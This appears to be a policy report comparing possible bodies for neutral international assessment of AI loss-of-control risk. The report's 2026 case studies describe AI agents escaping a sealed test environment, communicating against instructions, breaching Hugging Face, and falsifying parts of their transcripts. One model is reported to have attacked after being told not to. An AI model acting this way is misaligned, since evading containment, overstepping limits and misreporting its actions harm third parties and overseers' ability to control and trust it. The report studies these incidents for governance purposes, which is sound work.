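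An AI version could begin with models that anyone can download. American and Chinese scientists could choose one model from each country, agree on the tests in advance and run them separately. They would publish both sets of results, including any differences. If both teams had found that DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests after a simple trick, Chinese officials could not easily have dismissed the finding as American propaganda. The teams would also have had to run the same test on an American model, which would have corrected the worst flaw in the 2025 evaluation.

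The two governments would need to choose carefully what to test. Tests of hacking or biological knowledge can show the other side which abilities a government considers most useful, and detailed results might help an attacker. Tests of whether an AI agent accepts being shut down or stays within the limits of its task would reveal less. They also bear directly on loss of control, which neither government has reason to want.

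The most capable American models are closed, and their developers would be very reluctant to give Chinese officials an early version. Chinese companies might feel the same about American officials. Each government could test its own companies' closed models using the agreed method, but the other government would have to believe the results. A technically strong third country such as Singapore might repeat some of the tests if both governments and the companies trusted it to protect the models.

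Joint testing would also leave nobody free to speak when the two governments disagreed. Either government could delay publication, as governments in the IPCC can delay a timetable, and both might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness that their armed forces hoped to exploit. The scientists could reduce the risk of delay by agreeing before the tests that each team would publish its results on a fixed date, whatever they were. They could do much less to prevent the governments from concealing a weakness, because the governments would still choose which models and abilities they could test.

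## Could science academies or a new private body speak without governments?

Joint testing would still let the two governments keep a result secret. Scientists outside government can speak without official agreement, at least in some countries. Many countries have a national academy, a society of leading scientists that advises on public questions. Anyone can also start a new organisation and hope that governments will later accept it, as five citizens of Geneva did when they founded the ICRC.

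### How an academy gets its authority

The members of an academy elect new members, mainly for the quality of their research. The US National Academy of Sciences elects up to 120 Americans and 30 foreign scientists a year, and the government cannot add anyone. The ICRC's Assembly also chooses its own members, which keeps governments out in much the same way. Election by peers makes an academy's scientific judgement hard to dismiss, although a member elected for work on proteins or black holes may know little about AI.

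The American academy also has a charter from Congress, granted in 1863, the year the ICRC began. Under the charter, it must advise any government department that asks, but it remains a private organisation. Sister academies for engineering and medicine work under the same charter, and the three call themselves the National Academies. In the National Academies' *October 2024 Policy Statement on Objectivity Independence and Excellence* (2024), the academy's council claims "full autonomy" in developing advice, without undue influence from sponsors.

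Published procedures are the third source of authority. A committee of volunteers writes each major National Academies study. Under *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, independent experts whose names the committee doesn't know then criticise the draft, and a volunteer "monitor" judges whether the committee has responded adequately. The sponsor isn't allowed to see the report until this review is over. The Safety Report has no such monitor, and its own writers decide which comments to accept. But the National Academies keep drafts and review documents secret even after publication, so outsiders can't see what changed, whereas they can with IPCC reports.

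### Who asks the questions and who pays

A sponsor, usually a federal agency, pays for most National Academies studies. According to an archived guide from 2016, staff and board members agree with the sponsor on the exact questions, length and cost before anyone picks a committee. A governing board must approve the plan. The sponsor therefore has a large say in what is studied, though it can't edit the conclusions.

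Under the Academies' principles, their work "should have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on our advice". If no agency wants advice about loss of control over AI, the subject may not come up. The principles also rule out work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and projects that would require value judgments. Someone who read the evidence rule strictly could use it to postpone any study of loss of control until after a serious accident.

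Since 1997, federal law has required the Academies to seek a balance of views on their committees and to avoid members with direct conflicts of interest, unless their expertise is essential and not available elsewhere. CSPI, an American consumer group, reported serious breaches of both rules in 2006. It counted any financial tie within the past five years to a relevant company or industry as a conflict. The Academies reasonably objected that this definition included people with no stake in a study's outcome, but the problem persisted. In a letter about a 14-member committee, the watchdog POGO (2021) counted two members with disclosed conflicts and seven more with undisclosed ties.

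This difficulty would be worse for an AI committee, because so many specialists have ties to AI companies or to the foundations that fund safety research. The legal exception for essential expertise would probably apply quite often.

### The climate chapter

The National Academies help write a reference manual on scientific evidence for American judges. The latest edition, from 2025, was the first with a chapter on climate science. In January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general attacked the chapter, and the Federal Judicial Center, the co-publisher, removed it from its own version. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to remove it from the Academies' version.

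In July President Trump ordered officials to consider "debarring" the Academies, which would cut them off from federal funding. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Trump accused them of publishing "fraudulent, biased, and misleading" editions of the manual. Less than three weeks later the academy, which by then had a new president, took the chapter down. It said an independent review would examine how the chapter had been produced, not whether climate science was valid (National Academy of Sciences, *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*, 2026).

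The headline of Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026) describes this as a retreat, which seems fair. The Academies promise in their own principles not to remove past reports that have passed peer review. The chapter's authors, quoted in Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*, maintain that scientists, judges and staff had all reviewed it extensively. The Academies could answer that they are now checking whether that review was sound. But they had left the chapter up for months after the first complaints and took it down only after a threat to their funding.

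The critics were right about some things. The Academies had also set up a committee on how far climate change contributes to particular storms and heatwaves. Republican lawmakers complained that some of its members were involved in climate lawsuits and that its private sponsors included foundations known for supporting environmental causes. A study of loss of control that relied on AI safety donors would invite the same complaint. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, when asked about the judges' manual, said the judicial centre had dropped the chapter because so many people thought it "slanted in a particular direction". Kagan had not read the chapter herself, so a body can evidently lose its reputation for neutrality among people who haven't read its work.

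The pressure had started earlier, with the loss of federal funding. According to Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026), the Academies' operating arm lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Spending on its own work, such as committees and salaries, fell by 14% in 2025. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of the academy's studies, told Zhang that the leadership had tried to keep a low profile and that this did nothing to limit the attacks. The threat of debarment remained in late September, when Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) quoted the lawyer David Robbins on how a president's "apparent conclusion" complicates what should be an impartial process.

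The Academies had acted more boldly a year earlier. In August 2025, when the government was planning to repeal its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the Academies announced a fast review of the evidence, as Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* reported. No agency had asked for the review, and the Academies paid for it themselves, which SEJ's *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called a departure from their usual practice. The report came out about six weeks later and contradicted the government's position. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* noted the risk of a conflict with the president. The government repealed the finding anyway, but the episode shows that an academy can choose its own subject and publish within weeks. It could do the same in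 an AI emergency if it were willing to accept the political consequences.

### What the Academies have said about AI

The National Academies' most relevant work on catastrophic AI risk is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the Department of Defense requested. It mainly covers specialised tools that learn from biological data, such as programs that predict a protein's shape, rather than chatbots. The committee found that these tools could help design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. It also found that AI models were still limited in their ability to predict how a microbe causes disease, partly because there was too little data to train them on.

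The committee recommended that officials decide in advance which developments to look for, and did not propose general restrictions. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a scientist's commentary on the study, calls this a pragmatic alternative. If somebody collects a particular kind of data on dangerous viruses, officials would watch for AI tools with a particular new ability, and if that ability appears, they would watch for its products.

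In September 2025, six months after the study, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked. They were variations on a known virus and can't infect people, so the committee was not simply wrong. But its description of current abilities was soon out of date, while its list of things to watch for remained useful. The remaining bottleneck is physical. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it does anything.

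In June 2026 the Academies published a much shorter piece on hacking, Bliss, England and Vigna's *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). It had three authors instead of a full committee, and no agency had to commission it because a family fund paid for the programme behind it. Bliss, England and Vigna warned that AI was changing cybersecurity faster than society's usual defences could adapt. According to Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), they called for better software, faster responses and more sharing of information about threats.

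Neither work is about losing control of an AI system. In September, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) summarised what the Academies had done on AI, including studies of jobs, biotechnology, hacking and the use of AI in research. It did not list loss of control, although AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer. The if-then method would suit loss of control rather well, because a committee could say now which test results or accidents should lead governments to act, without having to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

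### Academies speaking together

One country's academy will struggle to speak for the world, whatever its procedures. The InterAcademy Partnership has about 150 member academies, including those of the United States, China and Russia. One of the organisations that merged to form it reviewed the climate panel in 2010.

The partnership already has a record on biological risk. In 2005 nearly 70 academies endorsed a statement on the duties of scientists whose research others could misuse. The American and Chinese academies both belonged to the working group behind it. In 2021 the partnership endorsed guidelines for biologists that it had developed with Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University. So Chinese and American scientists have repeatedly agreed on what responsible people should do about this risk. But these codes of conduct are not binding, and a text that 70 academies can accept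 tends to be rather general.

Smaller groups of academies can be blunter. Before the 2005 summit of the G8 (the G7 rich countries plus Russia), the academies of all eight members and of Brazil, China and India declared that the science of climate change was clear enough to justify "prompt action". The American academy signed while President George W. Bush was resisting limits on emissions. The Royal Society, Britain's academy, then criticised American policy in its press release, and the American academy's president complained that the release had misrepresented the statement. Academies that issue a joint statement would be wise to agree on the press release too.

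Russia left the group in 2014, but the academies of the seven remaining countries, the G7, still issue statements before each summit. In 2019 they issued one on AI's broad effects on society. A stronger statement on loss of control might influence governments in Washington, London or Tokyo. But China isn't in the G7, so a Chinese official could treat such a statement as the opinion of a rival bloc. To avoid this, the academies would have to include the Chinese and Indian academies again, as they did in 2005.

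### Private talks with the Soviet Academy

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, whose members met regularly from 1981 with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They discussed missile defence, weapons in space and how to verify treaties. The meetings were private and many of the same people came back each time, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments to it.

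The Soviet Academy was not independent. When the authorities banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, the Academy did not defend him, although it never expelled him. But the talks were worthwhile partly because the Academy was close to power. Yevgeny Velikhov, one of its vice-presidents, became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev and could take arguments directly to him.

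In 1986 Velikhov's academy also agreed to let a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists were taking measurements there two years before the two governments ran their official experiments at each other's sites. The group had no legal standing, but it had equipment, competent seismologists and a partner who could get permission from the Kremlin.

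The American committee still exists, and the National Academies list it among the bodies behind their 2025 study of AI and biology. It has also met with a group of Chinese arms control experts since 1988. In 2008 the two sides published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese. A similar glossary would be very useful for AI, because American and Chinese scientists may not mean the same thing by "loss of control".

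Such talks work because they are private, so they can't produce a public warning like the one the ICRC gave about landmines. It is also very hard to tell how much difference they made, because arms control in the late 1980s had many causes and the participants who write the histories have an interest in remembering their own meetings as important.

### Academies that answer to governments

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a ministry-level state institution. Its members elect new members, but the government appoints its president. The academy also runs more than 100 research institutes, some of which develop AI. The sitting president of the Russian Academy of Sciences withdrew from its 2022 presidential election on the eve of the vote, saying he had been pressured to. A candidate with ties to the state's microelectronics industry won.

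Turkey's government went further in 2011 and gave itself and its agencies the power to appoint most members of the Turkish academy. Many members resigned and founded the Science Academy, an independent private body that elects its own members but has no official role.

A joint statement with such academies would still have some value, though not as independent evidence. If the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a warning about loss of control, readers would learn that Beijing was content for the world to hear it, which may be harder to find out than the science. The American academy's signature would be weaker evidence of its government's position, as the events of 2005 showed. It would be better evidence of what American scientists think, provided that fear of losing money had not affected the wording.

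### The CyberPeace Institute

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which governments would promise not to attack civilian computer systems in peacetime. He also proposed an independent organisation, of a kind that had never existed, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which government was responsible. Governments never negotiated the convention, but the CyberPeace Institute opened in Geneva in September 2019 with money from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity.

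Digital Watch's profile *CyberPeace Institute* describes the organisation as independent and neutral. The institute aims to reduce cyberattacks, help the victims and hold attackers to account. It has worked on hospitals in particular, and in May 2020, early in the pandemic, it published an appeal to governments to stop attacks on health care. Smith and the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, signed it. The institute has since kept public records of cyberattacks on health care and of those connected with the war in Ukraine. It also finds volunteers from companies to help charities protect their computers.

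This work is useful, and the records somewhat resemble the ICRC's hospital data because they count harm to people as well as damage to machines. But the institute has mostly collected what others report and has not become the investigator that Smith described. To show who carried out an attack, it would need records from network operators, security companies or intelligence services, and none of them has to cooperate. Microsoft, which can see much of the world's internet traffic, publishes its own accusations against governments.

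The institute's neutrality is also open to doubt. Microsoft sells software to many governments and has helped Ukraine defend its networks, so Russia has reason to distrust anything Microsoft funds. In 2022 Russia blocked 27 non-governmental organisations, apparently including the institute, from formally taking part in UN cybersecurity talks. A Russian veto doesn't prove bias, since Russia dislikes many honest organisations, but it does show that one powerful state can keep a private body without recognition out of formal talks.

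The institute was still active in March 2026. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *CyberPeace Conversations* (2026) announces a series of small, confidential discussions for diplomats, officials from international organisations and other experts. Diplomats wouldn't come if they didn't take the institute seriously. But nearly seven years after the launch, Microsoft is the joint organiser, and no treaty gives the institute a task. The ICRC waited much longer, though, since no Geneva Convention mentioned it by name until 1929.

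If OpenAI or Anthropic paid to start a new AI body, it would have to spend years explaining this, however honest its staff were. The companies could still help in other ways, above all by handing over evidence.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The CyberPeace Institute has offices and staff but little acceptance among rivals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are better accepted but have little permanent organization. They bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days, and the participants, who speak only for themselves, publish what they agree on. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.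 Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu.

The scientists have called for rules much more directly than any official panel is allowed to. In Beijing they named five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. The Venice statement, which seems to be the text of Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed how to enforce them. Developers would have to show their own government that a system would not cross the lines. An international body would coordinate these national rules and could later set standards and check compliance, with market access as the incentive. In Shanghai the scientists focused on systems whose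 aims differ from their makers'.

Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists of this rank on such specific language carries some weight, but less than it first appears to, because people who think the danger is remote have little reason to attend the dialogues. Because Bengio takes part, the dialogues also don't independently confirm the Safety Report or the UN Panel's findings.

Little has followed from the dialogues. In November 2024, two months after Venice, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement came out of official talks, and there is no good evidence that the dialogues caused it. The idea of red lines spread to the much larger Global Call, but governments have not adopted it. The break-in at Hugging Face came close to the kind of cyberattack that the Beijing statement had ruled out, but the statement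 led to no action because nobody had promised any.

The politics have also become harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the White House sent an adviser to one of 2026's meetings who stressed adoption and economic growth. In consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked helping poorer countries build their own AI above it. The scientists' agreement has therefore lasted longer than any sign of agreement between their governments. The dialogues might do more good if, like the Cold War talks, they brought a smaller group together several times a year to work through technical questions in private, such as how to check compliance with a rule on AI self-copying without seeing a company's code.

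### The case for a new private body, and against it

Speed is probably the best argument for founding a new body. A handful of people could set up a Swiss association within weeks, write strict rules on outside ties and choose equal numbers of American and Chinese members. They could call for a ban whenever they thought the evidence justified it. Because the body would take no government grants, no president could cut its funding. Nor could a UN vote end its mandate, as one could end the UN Panel's in 2027.

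Money could be less of an obstacle than it is for the ICRC, because the body would be small. If it had 40 staff and cost $10 million a year, a $250 million endowment earning 4% after inflation would fund it indefinitely. Some people who grew rich from AI could afford this many times over. If the gift were irrevocable, the donor couldn't threaten to withdraw it, though critics would still ask where the money came from.

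The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is an early example of a new private body. Its second annual conference, in Paris, brought together more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. A membership that large could elect a council, as academicians elect their peers, which would give its statements more weight than those of a self-appointed committee. But people join an association with "safe" and "ethical" in its name because they already care about the cause, so an executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated is unlikely to see it as neutral.

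The strongest argument against a new body is that it could see only what companies chose to show it. Good statutes don't solve this. The body would need to offer companies something they want, as American aviation did with pilots. In the 1970s pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, removed the names and passed on the lessons. The regulator promised not to penalise most pilots who had broken a rule by accident and reported it promptly.

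A private body could do the same for AI companies, which would rather not announce their own near misses but would like to hear about each other's. It would learn more than any panel now does, and it could publish the totals. However, it would need regulators in at least the United States and China to promise similar leniency, and some protection from courts that wanted the reports. NASA is part of the American government and had the regulator's cooperation from the start. Even the ICRC's founders moved quickly to involve governments, and the first Geneva Convention followed within 18 months. So a private body could start and speak without governments, but it would need at least two of them to cooperate before it could say much that others did not already know.

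## How would each candidate handle the same two cases?

Two events in 2026 tested what outside bodies could learn and say about AI. In the summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and much of the evidence became public within two months. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government that they had found weaknesses in encryption, but have kept nearly all of that evidence secret.

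### Who spoke about the Hugging Face breach

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents on hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. With no person directing the individual steps, the agents got past the restrictions, exchanged messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent, and entered parts of the systems of OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July and involved about 700 agents.

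On 16 July, Hugging Face announced, based on its own records, that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions in its systems (KQED). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Other AI executives demanded details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach at a press event on 23 July (Fortune, 2026).

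OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report any of this in Europe. The AI Act's testing exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules too, as Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

Governments were slower to offer evidence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of "material national security risks" when neither AISI nor the country's cyber security centre had published anything, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. AISI soon had an incident of its own, which it explained on 4 August. It said that the risks had shifted and that it had changed how it ran its tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

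OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), admitted it could have reacted sooner. A 91-page outside analysis appeared the same day.

### What the outside investigators could see

Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the outside analysis after a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclosed their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, except for a general description of the scope and terms. They said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI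 commented on a draft.

These terms were fairly generous, but OpenAI also set the scope. It asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation of the breach were outside the scope. Nobody seems to have published an independent account of why staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, which is probably the question a neutral investigator would most want to answer.

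The evidence was also hard to handle. The agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, including a model that had taken part in the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra said the investigators did not think this model had deceived them but could not confirm it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, a problem the surgeons who counted mine injuries did not face.

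Two legal commentators, Arnold and Llerena, object that everyone known to have examined the breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams reports that they want an American agency that could compel documents and testimony. METR itself has asked for much deeper access, according to The Decoder. It wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to see how a model behaves after retraining without part of that data, which would take more than six days in an office.

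### The UN Panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The paper draws on both companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research. The Panel did not examine OpenAI's systems itself.

The Panel's immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. More capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and may learn to plan around safeguards that work today. The Panel also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for an international body that collects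 reports of them.

The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not treat its uncertainty as reassuring. It said that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. Giving no estimate was sensible, because one breach can show that a kind of failure is possible but is very little evidence of how often worse ones will happen.

In the brief, the Panel also corrected a weakness of its July report, which had left out experts who think the danger is remote. The Panel wrote that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible and others dismiss both as highly unlikely.

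The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. This is a good compromise for a warning, because readers get the findings quickly and can see what changes. A government that wants to quote the brief in a negotiation may prefer to wait for a settled text. The IPCC's normal expert review alone takes eight weeks, nearly as long as the Panel had between OpenAI's disclosure and the brief's publication.

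The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without making recommendations. But Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, presented the brief as a call for action. The Panel's press release had encouraged this reading by quoting one member, Qinghua Lu, saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

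Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the Panel's whole approach. They ask why it chose this case for its first brief and treated the breach mainly as a fault in the agents. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits. They want more attention to the company's legal liability, which would justify action without any claim about catastrophe. They also dislike descriptions of agents "willingly" taking risks for the group, though the Panel notes that such words are shorthand.

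They are right that a company's legal responsibility does not depend on a theory of loss of control. Liability could also change a company's behaviour sooner than research on training. But the Panel did discuss liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and of paying for losses too large for one firm, and its press release put neglected cybersecurity first. The environment cannot explain everything either. When AISI replayed its own incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after being explicitly told not to, so a company could improve its security and still have an agent that tries to breach it.

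Two of the Panel's members may also have conflicts of interest. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that Joelle Barral works for Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, while Microsoft owns a large stake in it. Neither job proves bias, and the two companies have opposing interests in OpenAI's success. But readers should be able to find out whether either person worked on the brief. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that the European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' interests, and the Panel could do the same.

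Other candidates would have found it hard to do better. The ICRC does not appear to have commented on the breach, and it has no AI specialists who could have assessed it. In February, five months before the breach, Safety Report chair Yoshua Bengio named agents with access to credentials and the internet as a growing danger, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). That warning was useful, but the Safety Report's writers can only review what others have published. An academy or a new private institute could have issued a statement within days, but would have had to base it on two companies' press releases.

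### Weaknesses that almost nobody may see

The second case is harder because the evidence is dangerous to publish. Encryption keeps payments and messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained both results openly, and neither affected any system in use.

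The next findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat, but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is newer encryption that uses different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

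The American government had already confused people. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, warned of "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that officials and the companies then coordinated their statements.

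*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government reportedly asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA has since disputed reports of such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret system of regulation.

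A Chinese official has little reason to trust any of these statements. The United States might be exaggerating the danger to hurry everyone towards encryption standards chosen by NIST, an American agency. It might also be playing the danger down so that the NSA could read foreign messages for longer. This suspicion has a precedent in 2014, when NIST dropped a random-number generator from its guidance after reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

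### Could anyone confirm the findings to a rival?

A neutral referee could confirm some attacks without learning how they work. It would create new keys in front of experts from both countries, use them to encrypt test messages, and give the company only what a real attacker would have. If the company returned the messages decrypted, everyone present would know the weakness was real. The referee would have to make the keys itself, because a government might otherwise slip in a real key belonging to somebody it wanted to spy on. The two countries would hardly need to trust the referee, since their experts could watch each step.

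This works only if the company can complete the attack. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, says that anyone can check a full attack that runs in a few hours, but an attack that only saves time is much harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts often still have to judge whether the proof's opening statement means what it appears to mean. If VandeHei is right that nobody has yet broken encryption, the withheld findings are probably of the kind that is harder to verify.

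Cryptographers can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, helped invent the technique in the 1980s. Using it here might be possible, but it would take a lot of work. Foreign mathematicians would still learn from the statement which problem to attack and that it can be solved, which is valuable information for a rival.

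ICRC-style confidentiality would be of limited help, because ICRC delegates report what they find in a prison to the authority that runs it, while here the rival government needs to hear the conclusion. The ICRC's tracing work is a closer precedent. Under the Geneva Conventions, warring states send it the names of the prisoners they hold, and it passes them to the prisoners' own countries. Each side learns limited facts about the other without seeing its files. A cryptography referee could similarly pass on a short conclusion, such as which systems to replace and by when.

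Legal privilege wouldn't remove the main danger either. It would stop a judge from demanding the referee's notes, but American officials are more worried about spies. In January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had broken into its servers and reached legally protected data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war. A referee is therefore safest if it never holds the method.

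None of the candidates could do this work yet. The UN Panel's papers have legal protection, but its resolution limits it to existing research on non-military AI, and American officials would be very unlikely to give its Chinese and Russian members a secret of this kind. AISI has capable staff but belongs to a close American ally. The US National Academy of Sciences may have the best starting point, because its arms control committee has held private talks with Chinese experts since 1988. The two groups could agree on a test and ask a small referee in a third country to run it. They would almost certainly need permission from the American government, which holds the secret and could refuse.

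A secret ability to break encryption is also unusually easy to verify. A company can show that it has decrypted a test message without hurting anyone, but nobody could safely demonstrate that a model had designed a dangerous virus. The rival would have to accept the word of people who had seen the evidence.

### The candidates compared

The table rates eight candidates as strong, partial or weak on each criterion. Ratings marked (J) are judgements, so a reasonable person could choose differently given the same facts. The others follow fairly directly from a body's rules or record. The safety institutes row covers the British and American ones, and the private bodies row covers both existing evaluators such as METR and a new institute.

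| Candidate | Neutrality | Independence | Evidence access | Legal standing | Freedom to call for a rule | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Strong (J): warring states accept it, but AI companies have not tested it | Strong (J): it chooses its own members, though states provide most of its money | Weak: no AI company has to show it anything | Partial: it has treaty tasks in war but only a general clause in peacetime | Strong: it has called for bans on landmines and some autonomous weapons | Partial (J): it can issue a statement quickly but lacks AI staff |
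| An IPCC for AI | Partial (J): rivals would share control, but the United States has left the IPCC | Weak: governments would approve the summary line by line | Weak: it would review published research | Partial (J): courts might come to rely on it, after years of work | Weak: the IPCC's rules require neutrality on policy | Weak: an IPCC cycle takes about six years |
| Safety Report | Partial (J): it presents both sides on loss of control, but has no American nominee | Partial (J): governments have no veto, but Britain staffs the secretariat | Weak: its writers use what others have published | Weak: its mandate comes from a summit statement | Weak: it makes no policy recommendations | Partial (J): it can publish updates between editions |
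| UN Panel | Partial (J): members come from every region, but the United States voted against them | Partial (J): nobody approves its findings, but its members' interests remain unpublished | Weak: it cannot demand documents or test a model | Partial: it has a UN mandate, which governments will review in 2027 | Weak: its reports must be "non-prescriptive" | Partial (J): its first brief took two months |
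| Safety institutes | Weak: each belongs to one government | Weak: a minister can change their purpose | Strong (J): they test unreleased models, though companies may refuse | Partial (J): they are official bodies at home but have no special role abroad | Weak (J): a public call for a law would probably need political approval | Strong (J): AISI reported its own incident within a week |
| EU scientific panel | Partial (J): it treats companies alike, but serves a regulator with an industry to promote | Partial (J): it takes no instructions, but the Commission picks its members | Partial: the AI Office can demand documents for it, or decline to | Strong: its alerts start a formal procedure in the EU | Weak (J): its task is to help enforce existing law | Partial (J): the AI Office must answer within two weeks, but no alert is known |
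| Science academies | Partial (J): scientists respect them abroad, but each belongs to one country | Partial (J): members elect members, but many depend on state money | Weak: they rely on published or volunteered evidence | Partial: some have national charters, but none has a treaty task on AI | Strong (J): several jointly urged climate action, though threats to funding may deter them | Partial (J): the American academies once reported in six weeks, which was unusual |
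| Private body | Partial (J): it could balance its members but would have to earn a reputation | Strong (J): an endowment could protect it if the donor gave up control | Partial: METR saw transcripts inside OpenAI, with its consent | Weak: an ordinary association has no standing in international law | Strong: its founders write its statutes | Strong (J): a small board can decide within days |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading because a weakness on one criterion can make a strength on another useless. For example, a private institute that is free to demand any rule will have little influence if nobody believes it knows what happened.

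The neutrality ratings are the least certain because they depend on what rivals believe. For example, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relayed the UN Panel's July warnings without criticism. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, so this is a small sign that Beijing does not regard the Panel as hostile, but it doesn't show how Beijing would react to a finding about a Chinese company.

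### One body or several

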